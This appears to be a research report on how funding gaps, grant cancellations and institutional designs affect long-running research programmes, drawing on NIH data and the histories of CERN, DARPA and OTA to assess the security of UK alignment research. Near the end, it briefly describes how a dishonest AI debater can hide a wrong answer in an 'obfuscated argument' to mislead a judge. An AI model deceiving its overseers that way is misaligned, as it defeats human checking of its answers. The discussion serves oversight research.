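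A British example is the Apple and Pear Research Council, which counts as a death in Greasley and Hanretty's data. Its industry was shrinking and a 2002 review had criticised its performance. In 2003 the government dissolved it and transferred its work to the Horticultural Development Council, so growers may have noticed little difference.

The opposite error, counting a body as surviving when its work has not, is more serious for alignment research. After the 2010 election, Britain's new government considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency. It kept the agency, so survival statistics would show no change, but took away its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what sellers claimed. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those reforms.

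Such a table also leaves out staff losses. According to Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year* (2017), nearly 10% of senior US officials typically leave in a new administration's first year, compared with 8% in an average year. The difference is small across government, but one departure can stop a programme that only a few people understand.

Carpenter and Lewis considered counting agencies that a government had deprived of funding but not formally closed. They decided against it, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often led to formal closure anyway. That may be true of whole agencies, but it is much less likely to be true of a research team, which a director can quickly reassign. A few researchers, including Berry, Burden and Howell in *After Enactment* (2010), have followed federal programmes instead of agencies, but a federal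 spending programme is usually far larger than a single line of research.

Survival figures for public bodies leave out the risk that a programme ends while the body running it continues. Nobody has measured that risk for research programmes, but it could be large. If it were, say, 10% a year in a body with the British average risk of 7.4% a year, the body would have a 59% chance of lasting seven years and the programme only a 28% chance.

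## Measured effects of funding gaps and short grants on research

Economists have measured a narrower risk, the effect of late funding on research groups. Most of their evidence comes from American biomedicine because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, publishes detailed grant records.

### Late renewals

The NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, usually lasts four or five years. The scientist in charge can apply to renew it, but some renewals start weeks or months after the old grant has run out. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) compared laboratories whose renewals came more than 30 days late with those whose renewals came on time. All the laboratories eventually had their grants renewed, so the results show the effect of a funding gap rather than a rejection.

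Tham used the payment records of 31 universities to follow each laboratory from a year before its grant expired to a year after. A little over 20% of renewals were late, a few by more than 300 days. The effect of a late renewal depended heavily on whether the scientist had other grants of the same kind.

| Difference from laboratories renewed on time | One R01 | Several R01s |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the worst month | 96% lower | Roughly the same |
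| Total spending, from three months before expiry to a year after | 52% lower | Roughly the same |
| Number of people paid in the month after expiry | 87% lower | 22% lower |

Laboratories with one grant took about nine months after the expiry date to return to normal monthly spending. The 52% figure slightly overstates how much they cut, because some of the difference comes from early spending by laboratories whose grants were renewed on time. Scientists who know that their renewal is coming can start spending it up to 90 days early.

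Someone whose grant stops paying them may still have a job, because a graduate student can teach for a term or a university can cover a salary. But an administrator told Tham that universities pay more readily for essentials such as live animals than for people. A year after the grant's expiry date, postgraduate researchers from late-renewed laboratories with one grant were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff.

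Tham found no effect on the number of papers. He considers the estimates too imprecise to settle the question, but the margin of error for scientists with one R01 is only about 3% either way. The laboratories lost the equivalent of about eight months' spending. A proportional fall in papers would have cut output over the next five years by roughly 14%, which the estimates appear to rule out. The NIH may renew its favourite projects first, but that would make late renewals look more harmful than they are.

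Scientists may have used the funding gap to write up finished work, or universities may have covered the costs. A count of papers would also miss a laboratory that dropped its most ambitious project and published just as much on an easier one.

### Staff who do not come back

Tham and other economists later made the same comparison using tax and census records, which show where the staff went. In laboratories with one R01, a late renewal raised the chance that a staff member had no job in the United States by about 3 percentage points, or 40%. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently, and they became about 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who stayed and found work earned about 20% less than staff whose funding had continued.

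Most staff did not leave, and a laboratory head can usually replace a postdoctoral researcher who leaves. This may be why a funding gap can damage individual careers without reducing the laboratory's output much. If so, the harm to a research programme depends on how easily it can replace the people it loses.

### Stopgap budgets

Late renewals result partly from the way Congress passes budgets. During a stopgap budget, the NIH keeps paying for existing projects, initially at a reduced rate, but it may delay new and renewed grants until it knows how much money it will have.

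The clearest case was the 1996 fiscal year, when the government shut down twice, once for three weeks, and the share of late renewals jumped. Over 40% of renewals were late at the National Cancer Institute, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), although both belong to the NIH and faced the same Congress. According to Tham, NIAID describes itself as "assiduous" about making awards from stopgap money. Data from two institutes in one year is thin evidence, but it suggests that managers can shield researchers from a good deal of political disruption if they accept some financial risk.

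### Long grants that tolerate failure

A short grant can affect research even if every renewal comes on time, because scientists will prefer projects that succeed before the next review. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. He put most of his effort into it anyway, and later said that his funding would have ended without strong results in time. He shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2007.

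People remember Capecchi's gamble because it paid off, so it can't show whether longer funding produces more discoveries. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examines this more systematically, in a study of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that funds people instead of projects. HHMI typically appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. If it does not renew them, it pays for two more years while they look for other funding.

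The economists had no data on the runners-up, so they compared the HHMI scientists with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended mainly on NIH grants. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as gender, career age, type of laboratory, past funding and past highly cited papers. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, and dropped anyone without a reasonable counterpart. That left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

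HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall, 55% more among the most-cited 5% in the field, and 97% more among the top 1%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. The keywords on their papers showed that they also changed research topics more.

The higher number of failures among HHMI scientists suggests that HHMI did not simply pick better scientists. But its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to take bigger risks anyway, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude this. Money may also explain the results, because HHMI scientists were generously funded and published no more papers per dollar than the others. HHMI also gives detailed feedback. The results therefore support the whole package of long terms, freedom, feedback and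 money, but do not show how much a longer grant would achieve by itself.

The theory behind the study is close to the commitment problem. Manso argued that a funder encourages exploration by promising not to stop after poor early results, even when stopping would look sensible at the time. HHMI seems to have kept such a promise, since a scientist's achievements barely affected the first renewal but clearly affected the second. A government would find such a promise harder to defend, because a minister would have to explain the additional failures years before the successes arrived.

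### The grant terminations of 2025

Late renewals are mild interruptions compared with cancellations, because the money eventually comes. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of science grants that were already running. Agencies had rarely done this before, and usually only for misconduct or other serious violations, according to *The ship is going down and we are powerless* (2025).

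In *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,291 terminated NIH grants and $2.45 billion in withdrawn funding. Early-career scientists were disproportionately affected. Between February and August, another 1,534 grants were frozen partway through, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026).

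The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most American academic computing research, cancelled two grants for a project on gender bias in software, although the project was making good progress and NSF had approved its latest annual report only weeks earlier. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes this case and reports that some researchers changed subject to keep supporting their students.

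A politically safe topic did not protect research either if the programme funding it had a politically disfavoured label. The NIH ended a scheme that helped 18 institutions hire diverse groups of young faculty, even though their subjects included Alzheimer's disease and the use of waste water to track public health. Lockridge, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*, quote one faculty member who had stopped collaborating much and "fully retreated into myself and my work". They favour the scheme and draw on only 28 interviews, but the cancellation is not in doubt. Alignment research in the United States could be similarly exposed, given that NIST removed references to AI safety from its agreements with research partners in the same spring.

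Many of the terminated grants were later reinstated. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that hundreds of the NIH terminations were illegal and ordered the government to restore some of the grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) counted 1,392 terminated NIH awards in April 2026, with $539 million unspent. That number of awards is well below the count by Oliveira and colleagues, probably in part because of the reinstatements.

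It is hard to say how much research resumed. Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* (2026) reports that the journal Nature found around 2,600 grants still frozen or cancelled in January but could not determine how many court-ordered reinstatements had taken effect. Scientists who track the cuts were still correcting the record in June 2026, when Scott and Ross's *NIH data updates* (2026) added 278 disrupted awards, more than half of which had already been reinstated.

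Of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees surveyed by the news site STAT, 35% said all their funding had been restored after cuts, 26% said some had, and 27% said none had (Healthcare Brew, *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?*, 2026). More than a quarter of the researchers surveyed had laid off laboratory members, and over two in five had cancelled research (Partnership to End Addiction, 2026). In a Boston Globe survey of 367 grantees in Massachusetts, a third had laid off staff and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad (Chemistry World, *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*).

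People whose work has suffered are more likely to answer such surveys, and neither survey has a comparison group like Tham's. Both are better evidence of what kinds of damage occurred than of how common it was.

Funding cuts can do lasting damage to research. The cuts disrupted more than 380 NIH-funded clinical trials, and *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* (2026) points out that an interruption can ruin a trial permanently even if a court restores the money. Computing-based research can suffer lasting harm too. The Harvard computational biologist Sean Eddy, who is 60, told reporters that losing his funding had set his laboratory back by a decade, and described the loss as "probably not recoverable". Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the bare desks where his team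 used to sit. He would like a younger scientist to take over, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts for 2026, but a full budget did not restore regular funding. The NIH made 66% fewer competitive awards between October 2025 and the end of February 2026 than in the same months of 2021 to 2024, according to *Data Show Dramatic Slowdown in NIH Grantmaking* (Agarwal, 2026). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2026) found that the agency was also slow the year before, then committed over half of its research money between July and September.

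The NIH's director told Congress that the agency would again catch up and spend all its money. A spokesman also defended its move towards paying more of each grant's cost up front, saying it would give scientists, especially younger ones, more stability (both quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Scientists who already hold several years of funding do have less to fear from the next budget. But with a fixed annual budget, the NIH can start fewer projects while it makes the change. A four-year grant of $1 million takes $250,000 from the first year's budget if the NIH pays it in equal instalments, and the full $1 million if it pays all at once.

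In 2025, the number of scientists leading NIH-funded projects fell for the first time in a decade, by 4% from 52,137 to 50,043 (CIDRAP, *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*, 2026). The larger effect may come later, because young scientists are reconsidering their careers. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers soon after the changes began. Barely half expected to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they would have expected to if asked six months earlier.

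People who say they intend to leave may not do so, and they may misremember how optimistic they once were. Still, this is roughly what the commitment problem predicts, because people were planning around cuts that had not necessarily reached them. Established scientists did the same. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) reports that one at the University of Washington postponed hiring a postdoctoral researcher when funding for the post became uncertain.

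### Whether the findings apply to alignment research

In one respect, a funding gap harms alignment research less than it harms studies that use mice or patients, because code, proofs and half-trained models will still be there after three months. A team can rent computing time again as soon as it has money, and a theorist can keep thinking without a grant for as long as they can cover their living expenses.

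The main thing an alignment programme can lose in a funding gap is its staff. This is largely true of biomedical laboratories too. In Tham's data, the typical laboratory with one R01 employed four people and spent about $17,000 a month before overheads, roughly four-fifths of it on staff. An alignment team with a few members is therefore similar in size to these laboratories, and Tham's results for them are a reasonable guide to how quickly its payroll would shrink.

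An alignment researcher whose salary stops can usually move to an AI company at once, whereas a biologist may have nowhere better to go and may wait for the renewal. A gap of a few months that a biology laboratory could survive might therefore leave an alignment team with no staff, in which case a late renewal would do more harm than Tham measured.

Alignment research as a whole could lose less from such departures than biomedical research did. Many of the biomedical staff who left their jobs seem to have stopped publishing, whereas an alignment researcher who leaves government for a company will often continue similar work there, with more computing power. But the government would lose someone who could check that company's claims, and outsiders might see less of the research.

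The loss from a funding gap depends partly on how many people could replace the researchers who leave. Thousands of postdoctoral researchers know the standard methods of molecular biology, but few people in the world have worked on a topic like obfuscated arguments in debate. Suppose four people are working on a three-year programme, or 144 months of work in total, and their funding stops for three months. If they all wait, the programme loses 12 months of work, or 8%. If two of them leave, and each replacement takes six months to recruit after the gap and another six to learn the work, the programme loses 36 months (25%), including 24 months because of the departures.

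A programme can reduce this risk by making its knowledge easier to pass on. AISI publishes its open problems, which helps, although published problems rarely include the approaches that failed. Having two people who understand each part of the work would help more, but a team of four can't do that for many parts.

Tham's findings apply less to AISI's own alignment team than to the outside researchers it funds, who live on grants. The team are government employees, and a British minister can rename or move AISI without interrupting their pay. For the outside researchers, the most useful finding is probably that a second grant offers protection. Charities and companies also pay for alignment research, and a group with two funders whose grants end at different times could keep its staff through a delay at one of them. A group that depends on the Alignment Project alone would have no other grant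 to pay its staff if its funding ended before AISI opened another competition.

Even a short funding gap may harm alignment research because AI is advancing quickly. The laboratories in Tham's study took nine months to recover, a delay that matters little in a field where a good question stays open for decades. At the pace of progress AISI has measured on cyber tasks, an alignment team that lost nine months might have to repeat its experiments on a new generation of models, although a mathematical result would remain useful.

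The same speed weakens the case for copying HHMI, whose scientists began to pull ahead of the comparison group only four or five years after their appointments. Research on debate has already had to change course once, so it fits HHMI's approach well. But a government that expects to need an answer within three years would be paying for benefits that, at least in biomedicine, took longer than that to appear.

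## How older public research bodies kept or lost their programmes

Governments have tried to protect long-term research with statutes, treaties, shared budgets and contracts, and several of these arrangements have lasted more than 60 years. The histories of individual bodies are a better guide than survival rates to which arrangements worked and whether they protected the research as well as the organisation.

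### ARIA's ten-year guarantee

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious British research that may well fail, including a programme on AI safety. When ministers introduced the bill to create ARIA, they argued that such research takes patience and that the agency needed long-term security, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021).

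The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* stops ministers from dissolving ARIA by regulation for ten years after the Act passed, until February 2032. After that, a minister who wants to dissolve it must consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could still close ARIA earlier, but this would require a new act and several debates, whereas Burnham moved AISI by announcing it.

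The Act also protects ARIA's choice of research. Ministers can give it orders only for reasons of national security. The chair appoints all the senior executives except the first chief executive, and a minister can veto these appointments only for the same reasons. ARIA may also favour research with a high risk of failure if the benefits could be large. This provision gives its managers some legal protection for tolerating failure, a practice that Azoulay and colleagues studied at a private charity.

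ARIA's budget has much less protection. The Act allows but does not require a minister to give ARIA grants, and the minister may attach conditions to them. A hostile minister could therefore leave ARIA legally intact with almost nothing to spend. The minister also appoints the chair and can dismiss them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), the agency remains subject to instructions from its parent department, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury.

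Ministers have been generous so far. In October 2025 DSIT, the science department that Burnham later abolished, published its plans for ARIA, AISI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research (DSIT, 2025).

| Planned budget, £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
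| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

The department called these figures a guide and said it might move money away from work that was not delivering. It set AISI's budget to maintain existing operations. ARIA's budget was to double while AISI's fell slightly. ARIA's statute does not seem to explain this difference, because the Act does not guarantee growth, and within a year ministers also found another £120 million for AISI, which has no statute.

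The July 2026 reorganisation gave ARIA its third parent department since it opened in January 2023. The Cabinet Office's account of the changes does not mention the agency, but the new science minister confirmed to the chair of the Commons science committee that the business department was now responsible for it (McDonald, 2026). No one tried to dissolve ARIA, so the ten-year rule remains untested.

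ARIA did lose its chair, Matt Clifford, for a different reason. He resigned on 6 September, four days after the public learned that he was taking a job at Anthropic. According to McDonald, officials had known since July and had agreed safeguards against a conflict of interest, and Clifford stayed until 6 November under stricter safeguards. The business department could therefore choose a new chair within months of taking over the agency. Since the chair appoints ARIA's senior executives, the choice could affect its research for years without any change in the law.

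Two days after the resignation, ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, told a House of Lords committee that "Aria still has to prove its existence", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). The agency had more than five years of legal protection left, but she evidently did not think this secured its future.

### The Haldane principle

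Under a much older British rule, ministers decide how much to spend on research and researchers decide which projects deserve the money. The rule is named after Lord Haldane, who chaired a committee on the organisation of government in 1918, and for decades it was only a convention.

Parliament put a version of the Haldane principle into law when it created UKRI. The government's first draft of the bill gave ministers the power to direct UKRI's spending but, as Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* pointed out, did not mention the principle. Weir, writing about the bill for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, lists a definition of the principle among the changes made before the bill passed.

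The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines the Haldane principle narrowly, as the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by other researchers. Ministers must "have regard to" this when they fund or direct UKRI's research councils, so they must consider it but may still decide against it. They can divide the money between the councils and give UKRI binding directions on how to spend it. A minister who disliked alignment research would have trouble justifying the rejection of one good application, but could probably move money away from the whole subject.

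The Act restricts ministers more tightly over Research England, the part of UKRI that gives English universities general research funding. Ministers may not attach conditions to this money that refer to particular research programmes. A university can therefore choose to spend it on a long project that a minister dislikes.

Burnham's reorganisation interrupted reforms to research funding. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reports that the science secretary and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, left the government. Ben Johnson, who had advised several science ministers, predicted months of wasted time as officials moved to new teams. Two former Conservative science ministers welcomed the change because it would bring research closer to business policy.

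*Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities* (Salmon, 2026) reports that McDonald promised to build on Vallance's work, though he clearly had his own agenda too. McDonald has also praised "fewer, longer awards", which would help long programmes if UKRI adopts them.

The larger threat was to the budget. In June 2026, before Burnham took office, the government cut every department's capital budget, which includes research, by 1% over four years to pay for defence. The October budget took another 1% from the last three of those years (Coe 2026, *The Budget*). Coe estimates that the business department will have about £1 billion less to spend, out of £62 billion. Ministers had celebrated the June 2025 research settlement as a record, but two governments reopened it within 16 months.

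Nobody yet knows how the department will divide the savings. A cut proportional to ARIA's size would take about £20 million from the £1.22 billion planned for it over the four years. That is small compared with its planned growth, but the statute would not prevent a larger cut.

Burnham also told UKRI to concentrate £1 billion on "world-leading clusters" of research and industry. This does not breach the Haldane principle, because the instruction sets the purpose of the money and does not judge individual proposals. Supporters of Jodrell Bank, a radio observatory, wanted the government to rescue it from UKRI's cuts, but the October budget left that decision to UKRI. Coe took this as a sign that the principle was holding.

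Many researchers had more to fear from their funder than from ministers. *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts* (Banks, 2026) reported that UKRI's cuts had already ended several large international projects. The article appeared eight days after the reorganisation, so the reorganisation is unlikely to have caused the cuts. In December, Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026) reported that the leaders of three neuroscience programmes were leaving Cambridge after the Medical Research Council withdrew core support. The council, now part of UKRI, has survived every government since it was founded in 1913, but its survival did not protect these programmes.

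The Haldane principle can protect a project from a minister who thinks it useless, but not from a cut to the total budget or a change in the funder's own priorities. In those cases, it also gives ministers a reason to refuse to save the project.

### Budgets that several governments share

The Max Planck Society, which runs more than 80 research institutes, is legally a private association. Germany's federal government pays half of the society's core budget, and the 16 states pay the other half under a joint agreement. A federal minister who wanted a large cut would have to renegotiate with state governments, many of which have an institute to protect. In 2019 the governments also agreed to raise the budget by 3% a year from 2021 to 2030.

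That agreement survived changes of chancellor in 2021 and 2025, and a court ruling in November 2023 that removed €60 billion from the federal government's plans. Inflation did more harm, because the Society's 3% increase did not keep up with price rises of almost 7% in 2022 and almost 6% in 2023. The parliaments must also approve the increases each year, so the agreement is a strong promise but not quite a guarantee.

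Inside the Society, a programme's main protection is its director's post. Directors usually stay until they retire, with a core budget and wide freedom to choose their research, so they can support one line of work for 20 years or more. When a director leaves, the Society often changes the subject. In 1980 it closed a department that had studied the consequences of nuclear war and other dangers of modern technology when its founder, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, retired, although the Society and its budget continued.

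CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, operates under a treaty that came into force in 1954. The member states set the budget together, and each pays a share based on its national income. A minister who wants to pay less in a bad year has to persuade other governments to cut the whole budget or take the country out of the organisation, and leaving attracts attention. In May 2009, Austria's science minister announced that the country would withdraw to free about €20 million a year for other research. Scientists protested, and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

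Member states can leave CERN, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. The other members continued the research while Spain was out. A laboratory with one national funder could not have counted on its research continuing if that funder withdrew.

In 1996 Germany, short of money after reunification, pressed CERN for savings, and the members agreed to reduce their contributions by between 7% and 10% over the following years. They had approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) only two years earlier. Instead of cancelling it, they let CERN borrow and spread the cost over more years. The treaty protected the LHC, CERN's most important programme, but partly at the expense of smaller ones. When the LHC went well over budget in 2001, CERN cut much of its other research to pay for it. The LHC started in 2008, three years late, and physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

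### Research centres under long agreements

Universities, non-profit organisations and companies run just over 40 federally funded research and development centres for the US government, including the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Each agreement between a government agency and an operator lasts up to five years, but the agency can renew it after a review, and many of these relationships have lasted for decades.

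When an outside operator runs a government laboratory, the staff work for the operator, so a new administration cannot reassign them as it can reassign civil servants. They can also keep their jobs when the government changes the operator. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over, and most of the staff stayed.

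The agreements do not provide the money, however. The California Institute of Technology has run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA since 1958, but in February 2024 the laboratory laid off about 530 people, roughly 8% of its workforce. It was preparing a mission to bring rock samples back from Mars, which an independent review had estimated would cost $8–11 billion, and the two houses of Congress disagreed about how much to provide. In January 2026 Congress declined to support the existing version of the mission. The agreement with NASA protected the laboratory throughout, but people who had spent years on the mission had to move to other work.

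### DARPA's short programmes

DARPA, the US military research agency on which Britain modelled ARIA, has lasted since 1958 with little of this protection. It is part of the Department of Defense, and the defence secretary can replace its director. It also does almost the opposite of what supporters of long-horizon programmes want. About 100 programme managers each arrive with an idea, usually stay for three to five years, and fund outside teams to pursue it. A new manager can drop a predecessor's programme and generally wants to start their own.

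This turnover lets DARPA change direction quickly, but it can also end successful work. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand speech. A system at Carnegie Mellon University met the main target in 1976, recognising about 1,000 words, but only with a very restricted grammar. DARPA ended the programme and did not fund speech research on that scale again until the 1980s. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM kept developing the statistical methods that later became standard.

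DARPA has also supported some lines of research for much longer than one manager's term. The network that became the internet kept its support under several managers in the 1960s and 1970s because each persuaded or recruited a successor who believed in it. No rule guarantees that kind of continuity, which depends on individuals.

DARPA depends on other institutions to train researchers and preserve unfinished ideas. Fisher, who spent seven years at DARPA, told the Lords that ARIA likewise could not exist without UKRI funding basic research. AISI's alignment team could divide its agenda into three-year projects in the same way, as long as someone else preserved the results and kept the team together between projects.

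### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. This structure protected the OTA from partisan politics about as well as a legislature can protect its own adviser.

Republicans won both houses in November 1994, promising a smaller government, and decided to begin by cutting Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Its critics argued that other bodies could do the work and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to be useful. Some Republicans also thought it favoured Democrats and remembered its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plan. Members of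 both parties defended it, led in the House by the Republican Amo Houghton. The House voted narrowly to keep it in June 1995, but the Senate did not, and OTA closed that September.

When Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), it lost about 140 permanent staff and a method for producing detailed studies that both parties could use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 but did not set up a dedicated team until 2019. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office still exists legally but has no money or staff. A statute alone may not protect an AI institute either.

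### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US government began building in Texas. It would have reached almost three times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had risen to about $11 billion, and expected contributions from Japan and other countries had not arrived.

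That October the House voted by almost two to one to stop the project. The government had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel. Opponents said the country could not afford the machine while it was trying to reduce the deficit, and complained of poor management. Some physicists also opposed the project because they feared it would take money from other fields. The Senate and most of the Texas delegation defended it, as did President Clinton, a Democrat who had inherited it from two Republican presidents.

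About 2,000 people worked on the Superconducting Super Collider, and many had moved to Texas for it. The United States later paid $531 million towards the Large Hadron Collider, where American physicists could work on some of the same questions. The cancellation delayed the science by perhaps a decade, and the country lost its lead in particle physics.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh as the site for an £800 million exascale computer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second. Data Center Dynamics reports that it was due to start work in 2025. Labour cancelled it on 2 August 2024, four weeks after taking office, along with £500 million in funding for AI research computers.

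The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the machine. John Womersley, an adviser there who had once run a national research council, told Times Higher Education that people at the university knew the plan "wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead.

The government said it cancelled the project because its predecessors had announced it without allocating new money to it. Conservatives replied that officials had expected the science department to underspend that year, according to TechRadar's *UK government cancels £1bn AI investment plan*. Both claims could be true, since an underspend in one year would not pay for a project lasting several. According to The Herald, an unnamed government source also told the Financial Times that the project made "little strategic sense" because it was designed more for scientific simulation than for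 AI.

The university, supported by computing researchers, lobbied politicians to restore the money. Coveney and Highfield argued in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024) that the country needed a plan that would outlast political whims. In June 2025 the chancellor who had overseen the cancellation promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025).

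The two decisions were only ten months apart, but researchers face a delay of two years or more. EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, expects the service to begin in early 2028. The search for a supplier started at the end of July 2026, days after Burnham abolished the science department, so the reorganisation does not seem to have held it up. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that the building's frame was complete by late September. The original schedule might have slipped too, so the cancellation probably caused only part of the delay.

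UKRI also decided to close the existing national supercomputer more than 12 months before the new one arrives. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called that decision inexplicable. He saw one benefit in the slow progress, since researchers elsewhere have had time to adapt widely used software to this type of machine.

### Politics and cost overruns

Of the three projects, only the collider had a serious cost overrun, and it might well have survived at its original price. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because in June 1993 the same House had voted by a margin of one to keep the International Space Station, which was also far over budget. The station had contractors in many states. Twenty-five states had competed for the collider, but most lost interest once Texas won in 1988.

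OTA had kept to a small budget, so the case for a political motive is much stronger. Closing it saved very little, but it let the new majority show that it would cut its own spending first. The Edinburgh project was too new to have overrun. Labour did face a shortage of money when it cancelled the project in August 2024, but ten months later it decided to spend almost as much on a similar machine, which suggests that it had not rejected the idea on its merits. Cancelling the project was easier because the Conservatives had promised it, and Labour could present the later machine as its own.

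The closure of OTA and the cancellation in Edinburgh fit Moe's theory that a programme is most at risk when its founders' opponents take power. The collider fits less well, because a president from the other party tried to save it.

An alignment programme is unlikely to overrun its budget as the collider did, because its costs are mostly salaries and computing time. At a few million pounds a year, it is closer in size to OTA. A finance minister has little reason to look for savings in a budget this small, but its size also means that few people outside the field will notice a cut.

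### The problem with studying survivors

CERN, DARPA and the Max Planck Society are famous because they lasted and did important work, so looking only at them may make their arrangements seem more effective than they are. The European Launcher Development Organisation was set up to develop a rocket under a treaty much like CERN's. It began work in 1964, and Britain, its largest founding partner, supplied the first stage. Britain lost interest within a few years and refused to pay for the later plans. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the members cancelled it in 1973. The treaty was not enough to keep the members together once the project was failing and Britain wanted to leave.

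The US had more than 70 federally sponsored research centres in the late 1960s, so a list of today's centres leaves out dozens that closed or changed status. Some of these still did well, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which lost its status in the 1970s and is still a major defence laboratory. Formal status may matter less than having a sponsor who wants the work.

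With that caution, the arrangements differ in how much they have done for programmes as well as for the bodies that run them.

| Arrangement | What politicians can still do | Protection for a long programme |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's statute | Cut the grant or replace the chair | Unknown, since ARIA opened only in 2023 |
| Haldane principle | Cut the total or move it between subjects | Against ministers' views on single projects, but not against the funder |
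| Max Planck Society | Cut the budget if federal and state governments agree | Strong until the director leaves |
| CERN | Cut the budget if other members agree, or withdraw | Strong for the main project, weaker for others |
| US research centres | Cut the money in any year | Keeps an employer in place, but programmes can end |
| DARPA | Change almost anything | Weak, because managers and programmes turn over by design |

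CERN and the Max Planck Society have the best record of keeping their programmes. In both, a politician who wants to cut the budget needs the agreement of other governments, and the researchers in charge can move money to protect the work they value most. Both also received steady support from rich countries that wanted to be good at science, and no rule can create that support. The Alignment Project also has funders in several countries and sectors, but this protects its researchers much less if each funder can stop paying without asking the others.

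## How long alignment programmes run, in and out of government

CERN and the Max Planck Society protect research that takes decades. Whether alignment research needs as much protection depends partly on how long its programmes run in practice. Nobody has yet finished an alignment programme that works for highly capable AI, but three lines of work have clear starting dates and records that reach into 2026: debate, the theoretical research of a small American charity called the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

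### Debate since 2018

Researchers have worked on debate for eight years and spent much of that time on one obstacle, obfuscated arguments. The original 2018 paper showed that, in theory, a judge who can check only simple steps could use a debate to settle an enormous range of problems, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described how a dishonest debater can create an obfuscated argument by splitting a question into smaller ones and hiding a single wrong answer among them.

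A 2024 set of rules for the debate avoided this for a limited class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) extended the solution to problems that people can divide so that small errors in the parts do not change the overall answer. Buhl and colleagues relied on the further assumption that people can divide problems this way.

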